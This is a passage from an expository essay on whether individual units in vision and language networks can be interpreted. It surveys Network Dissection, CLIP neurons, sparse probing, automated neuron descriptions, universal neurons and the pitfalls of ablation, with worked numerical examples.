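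A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If $M$ and $L$ each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough. The threshold has to be fairly low because $M$ covers only 0.5% of positions. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, even a unit whose marked region lies entirely inside it scores only 0.1. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

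"Network Dissection" checked its labels with human raters, who saw 15 images with the unit's most active patches highlighted. The network was AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognise scenes. People had found 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer interpretable. For these units, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the method's labels and 82% of the human ones, partly because Broden had too few words for simple visual patterns. In one case, people labelled a unit "windows" and the method labelled it "chequered". The vocabulary problem from the dispute over brains is therefore a practical limit here, because a unit that matches a concept missing from Broden gets a low score.

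The study also tested whether single units are easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Earlier researchers had reported that the two were equally easy to interpret. If that were true, labelling single units would be no better than labelling random combinations.

Bau and colleagues rotated the neuron basis to find out. A rotation replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all the units, without losing any information. Suppose one unit is active (1) for red things and another for squares, and call their activities $r$ and $s$. A 45-degree rotation gives two new units:

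$$u = \frac{r+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s-r}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

| Stimulus | $r$ | $s$ | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| red circle | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| green square | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| green circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If $u$ is 0.71, the stimulus could be a red circle or a green square. If $v$ is 0, it could be a red square or a green circle. An observer who reads both new units can still identify every stimulus, but can no longer tell from a single unit whether the stimulus is red.

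In the real network, the researchers applied a random rotation to all 256 units of the last convolutional layer. This reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotated network can still classify images exactly as well as before if the next layer first undoes the rotation.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and found a drop in both. They also retrained the later layers from scratch on the original units and, separately, on rotated ones, reaching 51.9% and 51.7% accuracy respectively.

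This is good evidence that the neuron basis in these networks was special, at least relative to Broden's concepts. It also confirms in a trained network that the same amount of information can be easy or hard to read one unit at a time, as the two four-unit codes for coloured shapes suggested.

### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

In 2020, Gale and colleagues doubted that such units should be called "object detectors". They studied a version of AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They tested 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers, using the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly.

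None of the units passed the strict localist test. In the last hidden layer, about two-thirds of the 2,239 units tested had a class-selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 images. The best recall at perfect precision in the study was 0.08, for a unit that preferred Monarch butterflies. At least one image of something else activated that unit more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did.

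Of the 60 images that most activated another Monarch unit, 59 were Monarchs, so the unit passed the 2014 test for an object detector with a precision of 0.98. But the collection had 1,241 Monarchs, so those 59 were fewer than 5% of them. The other Monarchs were spread over the whole range of activity, and 72 didn't activate the unit at all.

The unit's best informedness was 0.82, which is fairly high, but Gale and colleagues reported that more than 99% of the images above the corresponding threshold were not Monarchs. They called this a false-alarm rate, which normally means the share of non-members that cross the threshold. Informedness equals recall minus that share, and recall can't exceed 1, so the share was at most 18%. The 99% figure was so high mostly because Monarchs were rare, making up about one in 600 of the photographs.

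The poor recall at high activity is therefore stronger evidence against a Monarch detector than the 99% figure. Gale and colleagues accepted that the cutoff for calling a unit a detector is a matter of terminology. They suggested that a unit might reasonably count as one if, at some threshold, it has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The invented teapot unit also fails this test. At a threshold of 4 it has 70 hits but 496 false alarms, and at 8 it has 19 hits but 81 misses.

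A unit can fail as a Monarch detector and still be interpretable. The test considered only the network's own 1,000 categories as concepts, and Gale and colleagues thought the unit was responding to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other things. If somebody identified that feature, the unit might match it well.

They also tested activation maximisation. For each of 3,299 units, five or six people looked at a panel of 100 synthesised images and said whether the images had a concrete object, animal or place in common. In the two hidden layers tested, fewer than 5% of units got a "yes" from at least 80% of the people. Participants had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so units selective for those attributes counted as failures.

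The output units provide a check on this method because they are local by design, each trained to represent a single category. Only 59% of them reached the 80% mark, so the method missed about four in ten. When people agreed about an output unit, their answer nearly always matched its category. When they agreed about a hidden unit, their answer usually didn't match the category of the most activating image. For one hidden unit, people saw dogs in the images and the most activating photograph was a retriever, but the category with the highest average activity was "monitor".

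Gale and colleagues also tested three units that Network Dissection had ranked as the best bus detectors in other networks. All three were more active on average for buses than for other images, but none reached a precision of 0.75, and one scored 0. Network Dissection checks whether a unit is active in the part of the image where the bus is, while Gale and colleagues checked whether its activity separates pictures of buses from all other pictures. A unit that responds to large windows could do moderately well on the first test and badly on the second.

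### Spider-Man and Donald Trump

The networks in those studies learned from category labels. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, instead learned to match images with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes units in CLIP that resembled the concept cells of the human medial temporal lobe. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man, people dressed as Spider-Man, and an image of the written word "spider".

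The researchers classified a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic but had interpretable parts, and 6% made no sense to them. These judgements relied on synthesised images and on the photographs and words that activated each unit most, so they mainly describe the units at their most active. They also depend on accepting fairly broad concepts, such as one that includes both a spider and a man in a costume, which are different kinds of thing but which most people would connect.

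Goh and colleagues collected better evidence about one unit. They took about 650 images that activated it to different degrees, sorted them by hand into categories, and estimated how likely each category was at each level of activity. Thorpe's observer asks nearly the same question. When the unit's activity was more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% of the images were related to Donald Trump. The unit responded less strongly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Pictures of Martin Luther King Jr. pushed its activity below zero.

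A strong response therefore indicates Trump by itself, but a weak one could mean Trump or one of his associates. This is much like Page's example of the great-aunt cell. Bowers could call the unit local for Trump because it responds to him most, but Goh and colleagues also found that it helps represent Pence, who has no unit of his own. According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, CLIP also uses a combination of units to represent the vast majority of people it recognises.

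Places show the same limit. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the work, reports that CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. The researchers looked for a San Francisco unit and didn't find one, and the city didn't seem to break down into units for ideas like "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lay along some other direction or in a more complicated structure. Even a catalogue that labelled every CLIP unit correctly would leave out the model's ability to recognise San Francisco.

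The summary also describes a unit that responds to piggy banks and to written strings of dollar signs. The researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this unit. "Finance" would be a reasonable label for it, but "piggy bank" would seem just as good to someone who had tested it only with photographs of objects.

Feucht was unconvinced by the comparison with the brain. CLIP has to connect pictures with high-level meanings to succeed at its training task, so such features are less surprising there, although it is surprising that single units carry some of them. Feucht added that the brain findings are contentious, and that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 study, has come to doubt that line of work.

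### What the most activating images leave out

The 60 images that made the Monarch unit look so precise were 0.008% of the collection. Top images show what is in view when a unit is most active, which can be quite different from what is in view when it is less strongly active.

Suppose a unit's activity is about 10 for dogs and 7 for cars, with a standard deviation of 1 for each, and close to 0 for everything else. In a collection with 1,000 dogs and 1,000 cars, the nine most activating images will almost certainly all be dogs, so an investigator would call it a dog unit. But an activity of 8.5 is equally likely to come from a dog or a car, and an activity of 7 probably comes from a car. Synthesising a preferred image has the same bias and would produce a dog, because the method searches for the image that activates the unit most.

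In the rotation experiment, Zhou and colleagues found a direction whose top images consistently showed heads, but its overlap with heads across the whole collection was lower than those images suggested.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people could predict which images activate a unit. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then had to choose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would give 50% correct. The study covered 767 units in nine networks, with 30 participants per unit.

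In the easy version, the two new images also came from the extremes of the unit's range, and people were right about 80% of the time when the examples were real photographs. Synthesised examples were less helpful in every network. Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the networks by taking the new images from less extreme points, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activity. Accuracy fell sharply with real examples and came close to chance with synthesised ones. An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of images do, so people did much worse even at levels of activity that most investigators would call strong.

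The harder images may have belonged to a separate group that the examples didn't illustrate. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the units' activity and found only one, which tapered off smoothly. This makes a separate group less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a mixture of different kinds of image can also produce one smooth peak. In CLIP, Goh and colleagues found that what a unit responds to sometimes changes distinctly between medium and strong activity.

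The units that people understood best in the easy task weren't reliably the ones they understood best in the harder task, so a good score on extreme images is a poor guide to which units are safe to label. Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful relation between how sparse a unit's activity was and how easily people could interpret it. This result, based on human judgements of real units, agrees with the argument that sparseness and interpretability are different properties.

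They mainly asked whether larger networks have more interpretable units, which seemed possible because a network with more units has less need to make several features share one. The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable parameters, to one with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million images to 400 million. Units were no more interpretable in the larger networks or in those trained on more images. Units in the newest designs were slightly less interpretable than those in GoogLeNet, which was nearly ten years old.

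Network Dissection had seemed to show the opposite because it ranked networks by how many different concepts had a detector somewhere in a layer. By that count, newer and deeper networks such as ResNet were ahead of GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But a layer can cover more concepts simply by having more units, without any one of them being easier to interpret. When Zhou and colleagues divided the count by the number of units, an older network, VGG, ranked highest.

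The 2023 result also has limits. Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't test the largest vision model of the time, which had 22 billion parameters, because its weights weren't public. Their task assumes that features line up with single units. If a larger network represents more of its features along other directions, people could get worse at interpreting its units even if the features were just as easy to understand.

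## Do neurons in language models pass the test?

If features can lie along directions other than single units, it matters which units an investigator tests, and a language model has several kinds. The models discussed here are transformers, which split a text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. For every token, the model keeps a vector of numbers called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The attention layers move information between tokens. The *feed-forward layers* process each token separately and contain the units that researchers usually call neurons.

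### Neurons and the residual stream

If $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream at one token, a feed-forward layer computes its neurons' activities $\mathbf{a}$ and then its output $\mathbf{m}$:

$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}), \qquad \mathbf{m} = W_{\text{out}}\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{out}}.$$

The model learns the weights $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ during training. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry of its input separately, and each entry of $\mathbf{a}$ is one neuron's activity.

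The neuron basis is special because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with 0, their activities are 1 and 0. The 45-degree rotation that mixed the red and square units would turn these inputs into 0 and −1.41, and $\sigma$ would then make both activities 0. Rotating back can't recover the 1, so the rotated layer computes something different.

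The residual stream has no such step. An engineer could rotate it, make matching changes to the weights that read from it and write to it, slightly adjust the model's normalisation steps, and get the same predictions. Nothing in the architecture therefore makes a feature line up with one axis of the residual stream, although quirks of training might. Researchers say that the residual stream, unlike the feed-forward neurons, has no *privileged basis*.

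*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) suggests that this matters in practice. Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that would let Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The sets were about 100 times smaller when the components were the neurons' activities $\mathbf{a}$ than when they were the entries of the output $\mathbf{m}$, which lie along the residual stream's axes.

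### Probing with one neuron or with many

An experiment in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), amounts to a graded version of Thorpe's test. The researchers chose a feature, such as "this text is in French", and trained a linear probe to detect it from at most $k$ neurons in one layer. The probe calculates

$$s = b + \sum_{i \in K} w_i a_i,$$

where $K$ is a set of $k$ neurons, and it classifies the feature as present if $s$ is above zero. If $k = 1$ is enough, an observer can detect the feature from a single neuron, as in a local code. If the probe needs more, the code is distributed relative to that feature.

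The earlier toy codes show what a larger $k$ can mean:

| Feature | Code | Units the probe needs |
|---|---|---|
| red | semi-local | 1 |
| green | semi-distributed | 2 |
| red triangle | semi-local | 2 |
| red | local | 4 |
| red | exclusive-or (P and Q) | no number is enough |

The probe for green needs two units because each is also active for another colour. A red triangle combines two attributes that have their own units. In the local code, red covers more than any one unit's label. In the exclusive-or code, no weighted sum of P and Q separates red from green, so a linear probe fails.

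Gurnee and colleagues found the same ambiguity in real models. If one neuron detects athletes poorly but several together detect them well, each neuron might respond to many unrelated things or to a single sport. Checking which neurons are active together can distinguish these cases, because a footballer should activate only the football neuron if each neuron responds to one sport. This check doesn't help with a feature like "living female soccer player", which a model could build from separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer.

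The study covered more than 100 features, including human languages, programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people. The researchers tested seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and reduced $k$ from 256 to 1.

The best candidates for local coding were features of a whole passage. Single neurons, mostly in the middle layers, were active almost only in French text, in US patent documents, or in code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron was active for the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, many of which also use that word.

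Compound words gave a very different result. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that were active for "social security" but not for "social" or "security" in other word pairs, and did the same for 20 other compounds. They found many neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. But on a much wider collection of text, the same neurons were also active for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in an early layer responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

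Three such neurons together were enough to identify "social security". Each was also active for other phrases, but the three had few of these in common, so the sum of their activities separated "social security" nearly perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed. This is the same arrangement as in the semi-distributed code, except that each unit responds to far more phrases.

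### Why one good detector isn't enough

Probing starts with a feature and searches for a neuron that detects it, while Thorpe's observer starts with an active neuron and tries to work out what it means. A neuron can do very well on the first test and fail the second, because the probe's examples may leave out most of what activates the neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues probed for the titles of scientific papers and found another Pythia neuron, which had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.95. But titles accounted for less than half of its activity in the text. The rest of the active tokens were in section headings, which barely affected the statistics because the comparison text contained so many ordinary tokens.

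In this case the neuron passes the test with a better label, "titles and headings". Precision and recall can indicate what kind of correction a label needs. While probing for passive verbs, the researchers found a neuron with high recall and low precision, which also responded to neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. A second neuron had high precision and low recall for verbs, because it responded to most verbs but not to passive ones. Low precision can also mean that the neuron responds to unrelated things, as all the compound-word neurons did, so someone has to check what else activates it.

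Gurnee and colleagues thought it was extremely difficult to prove that even the French neuron responded to only one thing. It was also active for French names in English text, though arguably a French neuron should be. They couldn't rule out that it responded to some very rare phrase that a random sample of text would miss. Nobody can check every possible text, so the sampling problem from the brain recordings remains in a milder form.

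### Scoring a written description

Probing works only for features that the researcher has thought of. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) started from the neurons instead. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most, with the neuron's activity at each token. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of the neuron. A second copy of GPT-4, the *simulator*, used only this description to predict the neuron's activity at each token of some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activities, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0.

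Suppose the description is "days of the week", but the neuron really responds to Wednesday and to Philadelphia. These are invented activities for one sentence:

| Word | True activity | Simulated activity |
|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 |
| left | 0 | 0 |
| Philadelphia | 6 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 8 | 10 |
| and | 0 | 0 |
| returned | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday | 0 | 10 |

The correlation is 0.42. If the sentence were "We left home on Wednesday and returned later", the same description of the same neuron would score a perfect 1. A score therefore depends heavily on which texts the researchers use.

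Most real scores were low. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average as 0.151. OpenAI's summary of its paper, published under the same title, reports that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Scores were lower in deeper layers and much lower in larger models.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a neuron is uninterpretable. The neuron might respond to several unrelated things, or to one thing that people have no word for. But the description might also be bad (OpenAI found that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did), or the simulator might make poor predictions from a good description.

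GPT-4's limitations are unlikely to be the only reason single neurons scored poorly. Bills and colleagues searched the network's tenth layer for directions that GPT-4 could describe well, adjusting each direction to raise its score. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these directions averaged 0.718, against 0.147 for single neurons in the same layer. Because the search optimized the score itself, 0.718 probably overstates somewhat how well GPT-4 could describe the directions. Still, GPT-4 could describe them better than it could describe most single neurons in that layer.

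### Checking the best descriptions

Descriptions with high scores need checking too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. It tested each neuron on sentences that matched its description and searched a large collection of text for other things that activated the neuron.

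Only 64% of the strings that fitted a description activated the neuron (recall), and only 50% of the strings that activated it fitted the description (precision). Huang and colleagues use these two terms the other way round. So when one of these neurons was active, an observer who trusted its label would have been wrong about half the time, although the labels were among the best 0.6%. The standard was fairly demanding, since any activity above zero counted as active.

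Among these 300 neurons, the original score was no guide to which labels were accurate. Huang and colleagues explain why with a neuron that is active only for "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The original scoring used five texts that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts would expose the mistake is

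$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%.$$

They also trained probes to predict each description's concept from one or more neurons. A probe on the single neuron with that description had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.29 for a randomly chosen neuron. With 16 neurons, the score was 0.73 for those with the most similar descriptions and 0.69 for random ones. The neuron with the description therefore carries unusually much information about the concept, but 16 random neurons together carry nearly as much as the 16 with the most similar descriptions. This doesn't fit well with a code in which each concept has its own neuron and the other neurons don't respond to it.

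### Neurons that several models share

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for interpretable neurons without using labels. They guessed that if models trained from different random starting points all develop a neuron that responds to the same inputs, that neuron is more likely to represent one real feature of language.

They used five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran all five on 100 million tokens and, for every neuron in the first model, found the neuron in each of the others whose activity correlated with it most. Some correlation would appear by chance with so many neurons to choose from, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and subtracted the result:

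$$\text{excess} = \text{mean best correlation with neurons} - \text{mean best correlation with random mixtures}.$$

They called a neuron *universal* if its excess was above 0.5, though they admitted that no principled threshold exists. In the first model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in a small Pythia model and 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

Most of the universal neurons had clear interpretations. Many were active only for one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded most strongly to the letter and less strongly to tokens that began with it. Other neurons were active when the previous token contained a comma, near the start of a text, or for places in Japan. The universal neurons were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that each represent a single feature.

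Some universal neurons came in near-duplicates that resembled the ten units for red, though very few of them had nearly identical weights. They may respond to the same common inputs but each also respond to different rare ones. If so, a catalogue would give them all the same label and miss the differences.

The 1.3% isn't an estimate of the share of interpretable neurons, because a neuron can have a good label without a counterpart in another model, and one model might use two neurons to represent what another represents with one. Universality is more useful for finding good candidates for interpretable neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows universal neurons through training in five GPT-2 models and reports that they appear early and become more common, and that over 80% remain universal at later checkpoints.

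In the later layers, a universal neuron was often easier to label by its effect on the next token than by the text that activated it. One such neuron raised the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. In the last layers, many neurons lowered the probability of a group of tokens, and those that suppressed years were most often active when the next token was a year. Someone who looks only at the preceding text could easily miss these effects, which may be part of why the 2023 descriptions scored worse in deeper layers. *Circuit Insights* (2025) cites later work in which descriptions improved when they covered both what activates a feature and what it promotes.

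### Descriptions of newer models

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) recounts that later methods for describing neurons mostly build on the 2023 pipeline. Choi and colleagues made the largest improvement reported here. They described all 458,752 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B by generating 25 candidate descriptions for each and keeping the highest-scoring one. They also trained a smaller model to act as the simulator.

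Neurons in this model can have negative as well as positive activity, so each has two descriptions. One neuron's strongest negative activity came from text about the Pacific Northwest, and its strongest positive activity came from phrases like "east coast". A label has to cover both extremes of a neuron's activity, as with the neurons in visual area V4.

On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions had an average score of 0.61. Descriptions by an expert, who saw the same examples and could revise each description to raise its score, averaged 0.55. The specially trained simulator may give automated wording higher scores, but the automated descriptions also scored higher with an ordinary simulator, averaging 0.38 against the expert's 0.34. Since the expert's descriptions didn't score higher than the automated ones, poor writing is unlikely to explain most of the remaining error.

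These averages are much higher than the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, but the model, the texts, the simulator and the number of attempts per neuron all changed at once, so the increase can't show that larger models are easier to interpret. The pattern across layers changed too. Scores in Llama fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose, instead of declining steadily with depth. In several layers they clustered around two values, which suggests that some neurons are fairly easy to describe and others aren't. An average hides that difference, much as a single sparseness value hid the two groups of cells in the hippocampus.

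In sparse probing experiments, the effect of model size depended on the feature. In larger Pythia models, facts about people and programming languages became easier to detect from a few neurons, while parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some simple features became harder to detect from one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that a large model may replace one neuron for capital letters with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and all-caps text used for emphasis online. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons, although each might have a more precise meaning.

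Many researchers still think that most neurons fail the test. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) says that neuron activations usually have no simple interpretation, and *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) says that researchers can very rarely interpret individual neurons straightforwardly.

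A high interpretability score doesn't show that a neuron passes the test. *DUNE* (2026) describes three neurons in a small Gemma model from Google. Their automated interpretability scores were 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93, but all three responded to several kinds of text. The one that scored 0.93 responded to mathematical notation and to everyday prose, so an observer who saw it active couldn't tell which kind of text was present.

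The result also depends on how a model is built. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a model that keeps only its most active neurons on. Its neurons averaged 0.866 on a score where guessing gives 0.5, which was 43% higher than in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well (about 0.61). The paper also examines 20 random neurons from the sparse model and finds a specific concept for each, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

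Arora and colleagues challenge the pessimism about neurons in ordinary models. They found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce Llama's choice of verb form almost perfectly. The sets of neurons were as small as the sets of features from a sparse autoencoder, the usual alternative to single neurons. However, they accept that a fairly complete set still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

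When they asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method picked out 257 neurons. They selected 23 that had particularly meaningful descriptions from Choi and colleagues and sorted them into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". In the "Dallas" group, one neuron responded mainly to Houston and another to various places in Texas. In the "say Austin" group, one neuron was described as "words ending in 'un'". An observer could reasonably name each of these neurons, but would need to see several together to work out that the city was Dallas or that the answer was Austin.

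## If a unit can be interpreted, does the network depend on it?

A label like "words ending in 'un'" describes when a neuron is active, but a neuron could be active for exactly those words without affecting anything the model does. People often run together three different claims about a unit:

- its activity tells an observer something about the input;
- later layers use that activity;
- its connections store some of the network's knowledge.

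Thorpe's criterion concerns only what an observer can learn. Suppose a unit is active only for red things, but all its outgoing connections have a weight of zero. An observer can interpret it as easily as the red unit in the semi-local code, yet deleting it would not affect the rest of the network.

### Where a network keeps its knowledge

In their reply to Bowers, Plaut and McClelland distinguished the locality of activity from the locality of knowledge. In the kind of model they use, the connection strengths hold the knowledge, and a pattern of activity is the network's response to one input. They pointed out that distributed activity can come from either local or distributed knowledge.

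In McClelland and Rumelhart's word-reading model, the activity for "time" is spread across four letter units, but only the connections of the "time" unit encode that those letters make a word. Deleting this one unit therefore removes the word from the model.

Deleting the unit for an initial T would also interfere with reading "time", but it would do the same to "tree" and "toad". The retina is a more extreme case, since nobody can recognise a printed word without one, yet nobody thinks it stores a vocabulary. So if deleting a unit does damage, the network was using that unit, but we also need to know how specific the damage is to infer what the unit's connections store. Even very specific damage doesn't prove what they store, since the unit might only pass on something that other units computed.

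### Removing a unit, and what can go wrong

In the word model, anyone can find the knowledge by looking at the design. In a trained network, investigators usually rely on *ablation*: they fix a unit's activity at some value $v$, whatever the input, and measure how much worse the network performs. The effect of ablating unit $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = P(\text{normal}) - P(a_i = v),$$

where $P$ is a measure of performance and $a_i$ is the unit's activity. The usual choices for $v$ are zero and the unit's average activity. A variant called *resampling* uses the activity that the unit had on some other input.

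Redundancy can hide a unit's importance. Suppose ten units for red each have an activity of 1, and a later unit responds whenever their total activity is above 3. Deleting any one of the ten leaves a total of 9, so the later unit still responds. It stops responding only after seven deletions. An investigator who tested the units one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

Something similar happens in Llama 3.1 8B. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identified six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". With all six set to zero, the model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". The researchers then switched off nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers and tested every subset of the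 six. They scored how far the model's predictions moved from normal, with 0 meaning no change. The score was 0.06 with all six neurons working, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one missing, and 4.56 with none. The most effective neuron reduced the score to 0.68 by itself, but removing it from the full group made almost no difference.

Not every group has redundant neurons. In a group that helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the score from 0.05 to 7.37.

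The effect of removing a group of neurons also isn't necessarily the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) compares the two for 50 groups of 100 neurons. In 90% of the groups, the two had opposite signs.

Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance if $v$ is a value the unit never normally takes. Suppose a unit's activity is always between 4 and 6, and a later unit subtracts 5 from it, so that the later unit normally gets a number between −1 and 1. If an investigator sets the first unit to zero, the later one gets −5, a value that never occurred in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone.

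Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to choose between two possible answers to questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the activities they had on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. Their activity was almost the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model seems to need this constant signal, but there was no sign that it carried information about any particular capital. Without the second test, the 27% reduction would normally pass as good evidence that the 12 neurons help the model to identify capitals.

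Zero and mean ablation often agree more closely than this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares them on groups of neurons in several language models and reports correlations of at least 0.80 between the accuracy losses the two methods cause.

A further complication is that other units may respond to the ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. Many of the other components they tested, including neurons, pushed against the verdict more strongly when the core signal was stronger. The contribution of such a component roughly followed a straight line,

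$$E = E_0 + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal core signal and 0 for none, and $\gamma$ is negative. With the invented values $E_0 = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$, the component contributes −2 normally and +1 when the core signal is missing. An investigator who saw only those two numbers might think that the component had stepped in to repair the damage, although it was following the same rule all along. Because the opposition weakens at the same time as the core signal, the verdict suffers less than the core neurons' own contribution would suggest.

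### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) used ablation to question the growing interest in selective units. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, they tested a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For every unit, they calculated the class-selectivity index for the class that activated it most. They set the unit to zero and measured how much worse the network did on new images. They chose zero because, in their tests, setting units to their averages did more damage.

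A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. That relationship came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective units mattered no more than others. The researchers trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the five that generalised best were more robust to losing units than the five that generalised worst. They suggested that highly selective units might harm performance, and that studying them to understand a network might be misleading.

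None of this makes a selective unit harder to interpret, so it isn't evidence against local coding in Thorpe's sense. Class selectivity is also a rough stand-in for interpretability. The index of an on-off unit depends only on how many classes activate it. If each of the sixteen coloured shapes is a class, unit A of the semi-distributed code, which means "green or red", has the same index (0.36) as unit 1 of the high-distributed code, which has no comparable description. Morcos and colleagues noted that their results for class selectivity might not hold for selectivity for other features.

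### A bed unit and the bedrooms

Later that year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit reduced accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

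Morcos and colleagues could have missed this because overall accuracy is an average over all the classes. Even if the network could no longer recognize one of 365 classes at all, the average would fall by at most $100/365 = 0.27$ percentage points.

For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes always makes the damage look bigger, so for comparison Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the neuron basis and removed single directions from the rotated version. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing real units did.

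They confirmed that selective units weren't especially important for overall accuracy, but found that removing one did more damage to the worst-hit class. They also trained a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most from losing a unit, using only scores for how well the unit matched various visual concepts. In networks it hadn't seen, the classifier was right for about 39% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes.

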